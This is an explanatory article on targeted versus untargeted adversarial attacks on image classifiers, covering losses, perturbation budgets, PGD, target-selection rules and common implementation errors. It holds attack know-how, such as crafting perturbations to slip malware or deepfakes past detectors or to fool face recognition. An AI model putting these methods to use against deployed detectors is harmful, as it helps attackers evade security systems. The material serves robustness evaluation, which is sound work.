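# Targeted and Untargeted Adversarial Attacks: Losses, Margins and the Test for Success

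## What a classifier outputs and what an attacker can ask of it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture, usually a small one, that makes the classifier return a wrong label. The attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The same idea applies to programs that sort email into spam and legitimate mail, or files into malware and harmless software. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give three reasons to study these attacks: to defend a system that someone will attack, to find out how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machine perception falls short of human perception.

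### From scores to a label

Take a classifier with four classes: cat, dog, truck and ship. Given a photograph, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit and written z_j for class j. A logit can be any real number, negative ones included. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

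For a photograph of a cat the numbers might look like this.

| Class | Logit z_j | exp(z_j) | Probability p_j | One-hot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.68 | 1 |
| dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.25 | 0 |
| truck | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 | 0 |
| ship | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last column gives the correct answer as a one-hot label, the form used in training, with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Numbering the classes from 1 to 4 would be more compact but would imply an order that these categories don't have, such as truck falling between dog and ship. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, makes the same point about a shop's clothing categories.

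The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. It also has the highest probability, because the exponential function is increasing and so softmax preserves the order of the logits. A program that outputs only the label can skip the softmax. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits would leave every probability unchanged, and the gap of 1.0 between cat and dog makes cat e (about 2.7) times as probable as dog, whatever the other two logits are.

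Two classes can tie for the top score. This happens exactly on the boundary between their regions of inputs, which is where attacks push inputs, so a test for success should have a rule for ties. PyTorch's *torch.argmax*, which finds the position of the highest value, returns the first of the tied positions. With the classes listed as above, it resolves a tie between cat and dog as cat, and a tie between dog and truck as dog. Whether a tied attack counted as a success would then depend on the order of the class list. A careful test therefore requires the wanted class to score strictly higher than every other class.

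### Cross-entropy, and why training needs it

Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. This requires a measure of how wrong an output is, usually cross-entropy, −Σ_j h_j ln p_j, where h_j is the one-hot entry for class j. Since h_j is 1 for the true class y and 0 for every other class, the sum reduces to −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. In terms of logits, this equals ln Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y.

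For the cat photograph, the loss is 3.38 − 3.0 = 0.38. If the correct label were ship, the same four scores would give a loss of 3.38 + 1.0 = 4.38. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Grosse's *Training a Classifier* explains why classifiers are not trained to minimise the number of mistakes directly, even though mistakes are what people care about. Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A tiny change in a parameter almost never changes which class wins, so the number of mistakes has zero gradient nearly everywhere. At the boundary between classes the number jumps, so the gradient is undefined there. Suppose the cat logit falls from 3.0 to 2.9. The prediction is still cat and the number of mistakes is still zero, but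 the cross-entropy rises from 0.38 to 0.42, which gives the optimiser a gradient to follow.

Cross-entropy is therefore a surrogate for what matters, the predicted label. An attacker who uses the same surrogate faces the same drawback, because the loss can change considerably without changing the label.

### Adversarial inputs and the search for them

Training adjusts a model's parameters on fixed examples. An attacker instead changes the example, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and leaves the parameters fixed.

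The change must be limited, because an attacker with no limit could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. This limit is called the perturbation budget. It requires D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original input, x′ is the altered input, D is a stated measure of distance and ε is the largest distance allowed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three common measures. L0 counts how many pixels changed. L2 is straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, used an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

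None of these distances matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. In some fields, a small distance is irrelevant. Carlini and colleagues note that altered malware must still work as malware, however many bytes the attacker rewrites. But a claim of success means little without a stated distance, which lets others check it.

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem, to find the point inside the budget where the loss is highest, and use PGD to attack it. One step under an L∞ budget is

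x_new = Proj(x_old + α · sign(∇L))

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the edge of it. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, which amounts to climbing the loss itself.)

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) runs such a search on pixels scaled from 0 to 1. One of its two budgets is 0.1, the step size is a quarter of the budget, and the search takes 20 steps from a random starting point inside the budget. A pixel whose original value is 0.50 may therefore end anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. If the random start puts it at 0.59 and its gradient is positive, the step of 0.025 carries it to 0.615, and the projection returns it to 0.60. A pixel that began at 0.95 could rise to 1.05 under the budget alone, but pixel values can't exceed 1, so a second clip holds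 it there. All the pixels move at once, then the program computes a new gradient and repeats the process. The 20 steps add up to 0.5, enough to cross the permitted range twice, so a pixel that starts on the wrong side can still reach the other.

The same loop works for untargeted and targeted attacks, which differ in the loss and in whether the search raises or lowers it. The update formula doesn't contain the predicted class in either case, so finding that class requires a separate run of the classifier on the finished input.

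PGD needs gradients, and computing them requires access to the network's internals, which a white-box attacker has. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes white-box attacks as assuming full knowledge of the system. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can often only send it inputs and observe the outputs. NIST divides these query attacks by the type of output the attacker sees. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees logits or confidence scores and can estimate a gradient from many queries. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label, so they can check for success directly but cannot compute a cross-entropy. A black-box attacker can also run a white-box attack on a substitute model and hope that the result fools the real one. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge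 of the system, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

### The two goals, stated exactly

Write f(x′) for the class that the classifier predicts on the altered input, y for the true class of the original, and t for the target class. The goals are then:

- untargeted success: D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y
- targeted success: D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) = t, where t ≠ y

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses these conditions, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives them in nearly the same symbols. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) combines the two into one condition, under which an attack succeeds when the predicted class is in a set of accepted labels. For the cat photograph, that set is {dog, truck, ship} in an untargeted attack and {ship} in an attack that targets ship.

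The second set is a subset of the first, so any altered image that meets the targeted condition also meets the untargeted one under the same budget. A classifier with no untargeted failure within a given budget therefore has no targeted failure there either. This reasoning requires t ≠ y. A program that draws targets at random without excluding the true class will sometimes record a correct prediction as a successful attack.

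An untargeted success is not always a targeted success. Suppose the attacker wants the label ship, and the search ends with logits of 2.0 for cat, 2.6 for dog, 0.9 for truck and 0.4 for ship. The probabilities are 0.30, 0.54, 0.10 and 0.06. The classifier now outputs dog, so the attack succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one. The search raised the probability of ship from about 1 percent to 6 percent, but ship still has the lowest score of the four. The difference between the two goals grows with the number of classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so an untargeted attack on it succeeds with any of 999 labels, while a targeted attack succeeds with only one.

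Some papers compare the new prediction with something other than the true class of the original image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) lists three definitions in use: the new prediction differs from the old prediction, from the true class of the altered input, or from the true class of the original. All three agree when the classifier was right at first and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. They can differ when the classifier was already wrong. If it classifies a photograph of a dog as a cat, and a small change makes it answer dog, the prediction has changed but is now correct, so the attack fails under the conditions above. Under those same conditions, an image the classifier already gets wrong passes the untargeted test with no change. Carlini and Wagner observe that against a classifier with 80 percent accuracy, an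 attacker free to pick the easiest wrong class needs no change in 20 percent of cases. Many papers therefore attack only images that the classifier initially gets right.

### Where the chosen label came from

For deep networks, researchers more or less began with the harder goal of producing a chosen label and moved on to "any wrong answer" later. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave adversarial examples their name and posed the problem of finding the smallest change r, in L2 distance, such that f(x + r) = l for a chosen label l, with every pixel still between 0 and 1. The abstract speaks of maximising the network's prediction error, which sounds untargeted, but the formal problem is targeted. In the paper's best-known figure, AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labels every altered picture an ostrich.

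They could not solve that problem exactly, so they minimised a weighted sum, c|r| + loss(x + r, l), and searched over the weight c for a solution that satisfied f(x + r) = l. They used the loss to guide the search and the predicted label to judge whether it had succeeded. Their method has no fixed budget because it minimises the size of the change. To compare its result with one from PGD, an evaluator has to check whether the change it found fits within ε.

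Adversarial inputs themselves are older. NIST traces them to theoretical work in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with finding a gradient-based method in 2013, independently of Szegedy's group. Biggio's group worked with classifiers that had only two classes, malicious and benign, so targeted and untargeted attacks had the same goal.

### When there are only two classes

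With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so "anything but y" and "exactly t" are the same condition. The losses coincide as well, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and lowering one raises the other by the same amount. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) gives this relation between the probabilities as its reason for treating targeted and untargeted attacks as identical on binary classifiers.

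In a current example, Mamede and colleagues attacked 60 deepfake detectors, each of which sorts images into fake and authentic. The attacker wants a fake to be classified as authentic. This can be called an untargeted attack on the class "fake" or a targeted attack towards "authentic", and the mathematics is the same. Mamede and colleagues had to leave out one component of AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of attacks, because its loss needs at least three logits.

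Their detectors depart from the highest-score rule by using a decision threshold that is chosen on validation data and need not be a probability of one half. They subtract the threshold (in logit form) from the detector's score to get a number m, and classify the image as fake when m ≥ 0 and as authentic when m < 0. To run AutoAttack, they present the detector's output as a pair of logits, 0 for authentic and m for fake, so the highest-score rule gives the same classification except at a tie. When m = 0, their rule gives fake, while torch.argmax applied to that pair would return the first entry, authentic. An exact tie must be very rare in practice, but two reasonable implementations would then give different results for whether the attack had worked.

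Even with two classes, the attacker has to choose which inputs to attack. Mamede and colleagues altered only manipulated images, 2,000 in total, to try to get them classified as real. Carlini and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in malware detection, where a defender may care a great deal about malicious programs classified as harmless and hardly at all about harmless programs classified as malicious.

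## Choosing between any wrong class and one chosen class

Someone who proposes an attack has to produce altered images that work, while someone who proposes a defence has to argue that no such image exists within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues observe that most papers report whichever goal gives the stronger result for the proposed attack or defence, so the attacks tend to be targeted in attack papers and untargeted in defence papers.

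Both habits arise because every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack.

A defender claims that attacks fail, so ruling out every wrong class is a stronger result than ruling out one chosen class, the reverse of the attacker's case. Ruling out every wrong label for the cat photograph also rules out "ship", but testing only against "ship" leaves two of the three wrong labels unexamined.

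Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are "stronger". *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (2021) cites Carlini and Wagner for the view that targeted attacks are stronger, and Kurakin and colleagues for the opposite view, which it adopts based on its own tests. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, untargeted versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack cut an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1 percent, while every targeted attack lowered it by less than 3 percent. Much of the dispute is over the meaning of "stronger", which can refer to achieving more, by reaching a chosen label, or to being more likely to succeed, by accepting any wrong label.

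The 3 percent figure is still odd, because the targeted attack reached its label every time in Carlini and Wagner's own MNIST experiments, which set no limit on the size of the change. Each of those successes also counts as a misclassification. The search settings probably explain more of the difference than the choice of goal does.

### The smallest change that gives any error

For an image x, let d_t be the smallest distance at which some altered image gets the label t, and let d_any be the smallest distance at which some altered image gets any wrong label. Then

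d_any = min over t ≠ y of d_t

This holds because every misclassified image has exactly one predicted label. If we group the misclassified images by that label, the nearest image overall is also the nearest in its group.

Suppose the smallest L2 changes that make the model mislabel the cat photograph are 0.8 for dog, 1.9 for ship and 2.6 for truck (these numbers are invented). The smallest change that causes any error is then the 0.8 needed for dog. With a budget of 1.0, an untargeted attack or one aimed at dog can succeed, but one aimed at ship or truck cannot. With a budget of 2.0, an attack aimed at ship can also succeed. A defender can guarantee a correct answer on this photograph only for budgets below 0.8, while an attacker who claims to be able to produce any of the three labels needs a budget of at least 2.6.

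The relation also means that an attacker can run an untargeted attack by aiming at each wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) lists this as one way to run such an attack. Carlini and Wagner describe an ordinary untargeted attack as a more efficient, and often less accurate, substitute for this procedure. The substitute saves a lot of computation on ImageNet, where the full procedure needs 999 searches per image.

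Accuracy is lost because the equation is about true minimum distances, while a search only finds some image that works, not necessarily the closest one. An untargeted search on the cat photograph might stop at a distance of 1.2 when a search aimed at dog would have reached 0.85. This is why Carlini and colleagues call the untargeted goal strictly easier in theory but not always in practice. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that targeted runs beat untargeted ones in most of its comparisons.

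### Rules for picking the target

Carlini and Wagner use three rules. Their "average case" draws the target uniformly at random from the wrong labels. Their "best case" attacks every wrong class and reports the easiest, and their "worst case" reports the hardest. Other researchers pick the target from the classifier's scores on the unaltered image, taking either the runner-up (the wrong class with the highest score) or the least likely class (the one with the lowest). For the cat photograph, with logits of 2.0 for dog, 0.5 for truck and −1.0 for ship, the rules give:

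| Rule | Target | Distance needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | dog, truck or ship | 1.77 on average | How hard is a typical label to produce? |
| Easiest | dog | 0.8 | Can the attacker cause any error at all? |
| Hardest | truck | 2.6 | Can the attacker produce every label? |
| Runner-up | dog | 0.8 | Is the closest competitor by score within reach? |
| Least likely | ship | 1.9 | Is the lowest-scoring label within reach? |

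With a budget of 1.0, a targeted attack on this photograph can succeed under the easiest and runner-up rules. It cannot succeed under the hardest and least likely rules, and under the random rule it can succeed one time in three. A targeted success rate therefore means little unless the paper gives its target rule.

By the minimum relation above, the easiest-target rule measures the same thing as an untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner set untargeted attacks aside as less powerful, but their best case is an equivalent measurement that takes more computation.

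The runner-up is a cheap guess at the easiest target and the least likely class a cheap guess at the hardest. Either guess can be wrong, because a class's score and its distance are different quantities. In a linear classifier, the L2 distance at which class t draws level with y is (z_y − z_t) divided by the length of the gradient of that difference. Ship trails cat by 4.0 and truck trails it by 2.5. But if the ship gap can close by 2.1 per unit of distance and the truck gap by only 0.96, ship draws level at about 1.9 and truck at about 2.6. (This ignores dog, which the target also has to beat.)

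Finding the easiest and hardest targets requires a separate search for each class. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner instead sampled 100 target classes at random. A sample of that size contains the easiest class only about one time in ten, so it tends to make the easiest target look harder than it is, and the hardest look easier. The rule for choosing the target still mattered a great deal in their results. Their L2 attack needed a mean change of 0.32 when untargeted, 0.96 for average-case targets and 2.22 for the least likely class.

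Random targets are easy to choose, but they add noise to the results. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) notes that a cat is easier to turn into a dog than into an airplane, and reports that random selection made its results fluctuate so much that the details were hard to see. It proposes choosing targets by rank instead. Giving every method the same list of random targets would also make a comparison fairer.

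In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) study transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the altered image on one network and tries it on another. They use low-ranked targets to make the test hard, and conclude that the easy settings in common use can hide differences between attacks and even make comparisons misleading.

Some labels are hard to produce whatever the starting image. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested an attack with five different targets on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Against a ResNet, a standard type of image network, the attack succeeded 95.3 percent of the time with bicycle as the target and 14.6 percent with road. The paper explains that classifiers recognise some classes by features such as colour, which are hard to imitate with a small perturbation. Road was the hardest of the five targets on all five networks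 tested, so if a paper uses one target for every image, the success rate it reports could depend heavily on which target it chose.

### When many classes look alike

ImageNet has 130 classes of dogs and their relatives. An untargeted attack on a photograph of one breed can succeed by making the classifier predict another, a mistake many people would make too.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly, and made 289,244 altered images that fooled a network other than the one used to build them. About 71 percent of these images received a label that was already among the top five predictions for the original photograph. Since the correct label held first place, these images received one of only four wrong classes out of a possible 999.

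Of the altered images of canines, 84.6 percent received the label of another canine. A wrong label drawn at random would be a canine 13 percent of the time. For birds the figures are 71.4 percent and about 6 percent, and for cats and their relatives they are 51.3 percent and about 1 percent. These figures are for transferred attacks, and a search run directly on the target network might produce a different distribution of errors.

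Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. It should when measuring worst-case accuracy, because both answers are wrong. But an untargeted success rate on ImageNet overstates the harm, because it counts confusing two similar breeds as a full success.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least likely rule. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) presents it as a way to find more interesting errors, such as confusing a person with a bird, because confusing two dog breeds has little impact. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likewise explains that the rule avoids trivial errors between similar classes. The runner-up rule tends to produce such errors, since the runner-up for a photograph of one breed is often another breed. A random target falls between the two in difficulty, but closer to the least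 likely class, since about 87 percent of random targets for a dog photograph are not canines.

### What a fixed target costs

A fixed target usually makes the search longer. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposes a score-based black-box attack and measures this difference. At each step, the attack changes a randomly placed square of the image, within the budget, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The paper tests both targeted and untargeted versions on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 images for each and an L∞ budget of 0.05 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

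| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted label | any wrong class | one class, random for each image |
| Loss | margin between true class and best other class | cross-entropy on the target |
| Area of first squares | 5% of the image | 1% of the image |
| Query limit | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Average queries | 197 | 4,584 |
| Median queries | 24 | 2,859 |

The average number of queries rises about 23-fold and the median about 119-fold from the untargeted to the targeted attack. The setups differ, so the chosen target does not account for all of the increase. The untargeted average leaves out the 0.3 percent of images on which the attack ran out of queries. Even if each of those had needed 100,000 queries, the average would be only about 500, roughly a ninth of the targeted average.

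The change of loss probably narrowed the gap in query counts between the targeted and untargeted attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to cross-entropy for the targeted attack because a margin loss used queries less efficiently there, so with the margin loss for both, the targeted attack would have needed even more queries.

Under an L2 budget, the targeted attack also failed more often. It failed on 33.5 percent of images with a limit of 60,000 queries, compared with 7.1 percent for the untargeted attack with a limit of 10,000, though the targeted attack was tested on a smaller sample of 200 images.

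How many more queries a targeted attack needs than an untargeted one depends heavily on what the attacker already has. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes an attacker who has 20 substitute networks, uses them to build each altered image, and queries the attacked model only to adjust the weight of each substitute. Against VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier, this took an average of 3.0 queries for a targeted attack and 1.2 for an untargeted one. TREMBA, a rival method in the same comparison, needed 92 and 2.4 respectively.

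Even an attacker who makes no queries needs more computation for a targeted attack. Zhao and colleagues found that untargeted transfer attacks converge quickly, while targeted ones need many more iterations. Researchers had commonly stopped at 20 iterations or fewer, and Zhao and colleagues think this is the main reason targeted transfer looked so difficult.

### When the application settles the goal

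The attacker's purpose often leaves only one sensible goal. *Security Matters* (2018) describes intrusion detection as mainly a two-class task, so in most cases the two goals coincide because there is only one wrong class. With more classes, they can differ. If a scanner sorts files into "harmless" and several families of malware, getting a worm labelled as a trojan is an untargeted success, but the scanner still blocks the file. Only the label "harmless" helps the attacker, so a defender who wants to know how often malware gets through should count the attacks that produce that label.

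Impersonation also requires a target. Someone who wants a face-recognition lock to admit them as the head of security fails if it recognises them as a stranger. If the lock opens for any employee, the attacker can accept any label in that set, which makes the task easier. A person on a watch list who wants to walk past a camera can accept any name other than their own, and choosing a particular one would make the attack harder.

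Attacks on voice commands, like impersonation, need one chosen class. Carlini and Wagner mention hidden audio that makes a phone open a malicious web page. This attack has to be targeted because a random recognition error would be useless to the attacker.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't know the list of labels. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* includes an untargeted attack on Google's commercial image-labelling service, whose label set was largely unknown to the researchers. They counted any change in the top label as a success and reported a 91 percent success rate on 100 images, using an average of 2.9 queries per image. Because the service returns labels at several levels of generality, this count could include a change from "dog" to "mammal", which isn't an error.

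The ordinary untargeted goal can also be too weak when a service shows its user several labels, because the correct label may drop to second place and still be shown. *Security Matters* credits Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with a stricter goal for such cases, in which the attacker must push the correct label out of the top k.

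## Building the loss for a chosen class

After picking a target class t, the attacker needs a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards predicting t. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss from training, computed with t as the label instead of the true class.

### From a one-hot vector to a gradient

Take the cat photograph again, with ship as the target. In training, the one-hot vector would have its 1 at cat. The attacker moves the 1 to ship and leaves the rest of the formula alone. The result is the targeted cross-entropy:

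L_t = −ln p_t = −z_t + ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

The loss falls when the target's logit rises or when any other logit drops. To find out how much each logit matters, differentiate with respect to z_j. The derivative of ln Σ_k exp(z_k) is exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k), which is p_j. The term −z_t adds −1 when j is the target and nothing otherwise. So

∂L_t/∂z_j = p_j − h_j

or, for the whole list of classes, the probability vector minus the one-hot vector. The table works this out for the photograph and then moves each logit by one full unit of the gradient, downhill.

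| Class | Logit | Probability p_j | h_j | Gradient p_j − h_j | Logit after the step | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.0 | 0.681 | 0 | 0.681 | 2.319 | 0.551 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.251 | 0 | 0.251 | 1.749 | 0.312 |
| truck | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.444 | 0.084 |
| ship | −1.0 | 0.012 | 1 | −0.988 | −0.012 | 0.053 |

The loss drops from 4.38 to 2.93. The gradient entries add up to zero, so the upward push on ship equals the total downward push on the other three classes. Each of those three receives a part of the downward push proportional to its probability, and cat, currently the most probable class, receives about 69 percent.

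A real attacker can change the logits only by changing the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is Σ_j (p_j − h_j) ∇z_j, where ∇z_j describes how logit j responds to each pixel. Changing a pixel to raise the ship logit may also raise the dog logit, so a step in the pixels rarely moves the logits in the proportions shown in the table.

### Lowering the true class without choosing a replacement

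An untargeted attack keeps the 1 in the one-hot vector at cat and increases the ordinary training loss, −ln p_y, instead of decreasing it. The gradient is again the probabilities minus that vector: −0.319 for cat, 0.251 for dog, 0.056 for truck and 0.012 for ship. Adding the gradient to the logits lowers the cat logit from 3.0 to 2.68 and raises the other three. The probability of cat falls from 0.681 to 0.557, and the loss rises from 0.38 to 0.59.

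Dog receives 79 percent of the upward push and ship only 4 percent. The attacker did not choose dog; it gets the largest share because it already had the highest probability among the wrong classes, and the shares will shift as the probabilities do. The loss depends only on p_y. If the probability of cat is 0.30, the loss is 1.20 however the other 0.70 is divided among the three wrong classes.

Untargeted cross-entropy can make the search less effective even when any wrong class will do. According to *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), it pushes towards many wrong classes at once, which makes it hard to concentrate the attack on one. The paper reports PGD attacks with several losses on 29 classifiers trained to resist attack. The untargeted margin (the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit)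 reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy did on 26 of the 29. The gap was usually a few points or less, but on one ImageNet model accuracy was 67.6 percent with cross-entropy and 59.8 percent with the margin. The three exceptions were also ImageNet models, with differences of about 0.2 points or less.

As Xie and colleagues note, ln p_k − ln p_y equals z_k − z_y, because the logarithm of the summed exponentials appears in both log-probabilities and cancels. If k is the strongest wrong class, the untargeted margin therefore equals the untargeted cross-entropy plus ln p_k.

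### Two sign conventions and the mistakes they invite

The targeted attack lowers −ln p_t, and the untargeted attack raises −ln p_y. Their code differs in the label passed to the loss and in the direction of the step. A programmer who switches from one attack to the other but changes only one of these gets an attack that lowers p_t or raises p_y.

| Label passed to the loss | Search lowers −ln p | Search raises −ln p |
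|---|---|---|
| ship (t) | Correct targeted attack: ship goes from 0.012 to 0.053 | Mistake: ship falls to 0.003 and cat rises to 0.777 |
| cat (y) | Mistake: cat rises from 0.681 to 0.783 | Correct untargeted attack: cat falls to 0.557 |

Both mistakes make the classifier more confident in the right answer. The program runs without an error and reports few or no successes, as it would against a strong defence. A quick check is to print the probability of the label after a few steps, since p_t should rise in a targeted attack and p_y should fall in an untargeted one.

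The notation in published papers makes the mix-up easier. Xie and colleagues write targeted cross-entropy as ln p, without the minus sign, so their search has to maximize it. Copying that formula into a program that minimizes its loss makes the attack lower the target class's probability instead of raising it. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) uses one symbol, y, for the true label in an untargeted attack and the target label in a targeted one, along with a multiplier m that is +1 or −1. The algorithm is correct, but anyone switching between the two attacks has to change both y and m.

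The first version of Carlini and Wagner's paper has a sign error in its description of the fast gradient sign method, a one-step ancestor of PGD. The description uses a "target label" but adds the sign of the gradient to the image to maximise the loss, which moves the image away from the target. The revised version subtracts the sign to minimise the loss.

### The targeted margin as a loss

An alternative is to optimise the targeted margin T, the logit of t minus the highest logit among all other classes. Since searches usually minimise a loss, the loss is −T = (max over k ≠ t of z_k) − z_t. For the cat photograph with ship as the target, it is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0. Its gradient with respect to the logits is +1 for cat, −1 for ship and 0 for dog and truck, so only two logits affect the loss at a time.

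One full step lowers cat's score from 3.0 to 2.0 and raises ship's from −1.0 to 0. It leaves dog's at 2.0, now tied with cat's. From here the strongest rival may alternate between dog and cat, whereas cross-entropy lowers both scores from the start.

This may be why the margin loss used queries inefficiently in the targeted version of Square Attack, particularly on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring rival class varies between iterations, so the changes made to the image tend to cancel each other.

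For example, suppose the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.9 for dog, 0.5 for truck and 0 for ship, the target. One random square lowers cat to 1.7 and raises dog to 1.95. The next lowers dog to 1.75 but raises cat to 1.94. The margin loss falls from 2.00 to 1.95 to 1.94, so the attack keeps both squares, although cat has regained most of what it lost. The cross-entropy goes from 2.82 to 2.72 to 2.73, so an attack using it would keep the first square and reject the second.

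Andriushchenko and colleagues only hypothesize that the cancelling explains the poor query efficiency they observed. They don't report an experiment that counts how often the rival changes or that isolates the effect from other differences between the losses. The explanation seems plausible for a random search, which accepts or rejects whole squares based only on the loss value.

In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) also found that cross-entropy was faster than the margin for gradient-based attacks, provided the comparison was fair. They made 1,000 targeted adversarial images from ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-50 and counted the iterations until the prediction changed to the target. In one experiment they multiplied every method's gradient by the same constant, and in the other they rescaled each step so that every method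 added the same amount of perturbation.

| Loss | Iterations, same multiplier | Iterations, same perturbation per step |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of its gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Targeted margin | 126 | 95 |

Taking the sign of the gradient is slowest when the steps are equal in size. It looks fastest with a shared multiplier because the sign operation makes each step larger. Cross-entropy also needed the smallest total L2 change.

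Ozbulak and colleagues attribute cross-entropy's speed to the start of the search. While the classifier is still confident in the original class, the loss gradient is almost exactly +1 on that class's logit and −1 on the target's, so each step lowers the original logit and raises the target logit. This explains why cross-entropy is faster than using the target logit alone, which does nothing to the original class, but not why it is faster than the margin loss, which has the same gradient at that point. Their version of the margin attack used separate, adjustable multipliers for its two parts and aimed for a lead of 20 logits, which may have slowed it down.

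### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

In the best-known comparison of losses for targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner reached the opposite conclusion. They looked for the smallest L2 change by minimising D(x, x′) + c·f(x′), where f is meant to be zero or less when the attack has succeeded. They tried seven versions of f on 1,000 instances, searching for the weight c in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps each. The seven versions may not all have the intended property. The figures below are for MNIST digits, with pixels written as ½(tanh w + 1) so that w can vary freely while each pixel stays between 0 and 1. Each entry is the mean L2 distortion, followed by the success rate where it was below 100 percent.

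| Objective | Built from | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | labelled cross-entropy | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| f2 | margin between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | smoothed f2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 0.5 minus p_t, floored at 0 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | logarithm of p_t | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
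| f6 | −T, floored at 0 | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| f7 | smoothed f6 | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |

With f6, the most effective loss in the tests, the hardest target class required about three times as much distortion as the easiest. For random targets, f1 required only 25 percent more distortion than f6, so the choice of target mattered much more than the choice between these two losses.

Among the four objectives that always succeeded on random targets, cross-entropy (f1) performed worst. Carlini and Wagner conclude that it was the worst of all seven, which their table doesn't literally support, because f2, f3 and f4 failed on roughly half the instances. The mean distortions for those three cover only the successes, presumably the easier cases. The same conclusion appears in the first version of the paper, which tested untargeted attacks. In that version, f1 did have the highest mean of all seven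 with the change of variable, 2.03 against 1.11 for f6.

The revised paper prints f5 as −log(2p_t − 2), which can't be right, because 2p_t − 2 is negative for any probability below 1 and so has no real logarithm. In the first version, f5 is −log(2 − 2p_y), which makes sense and equals zero when the true class has a probability of one half. The natural targeted counterpart is −log(2p_t), which equals zero when the target has a probability of one half. The paper converts f4 in the same way, from p_y − 0.5 to 0.5 − p_t.

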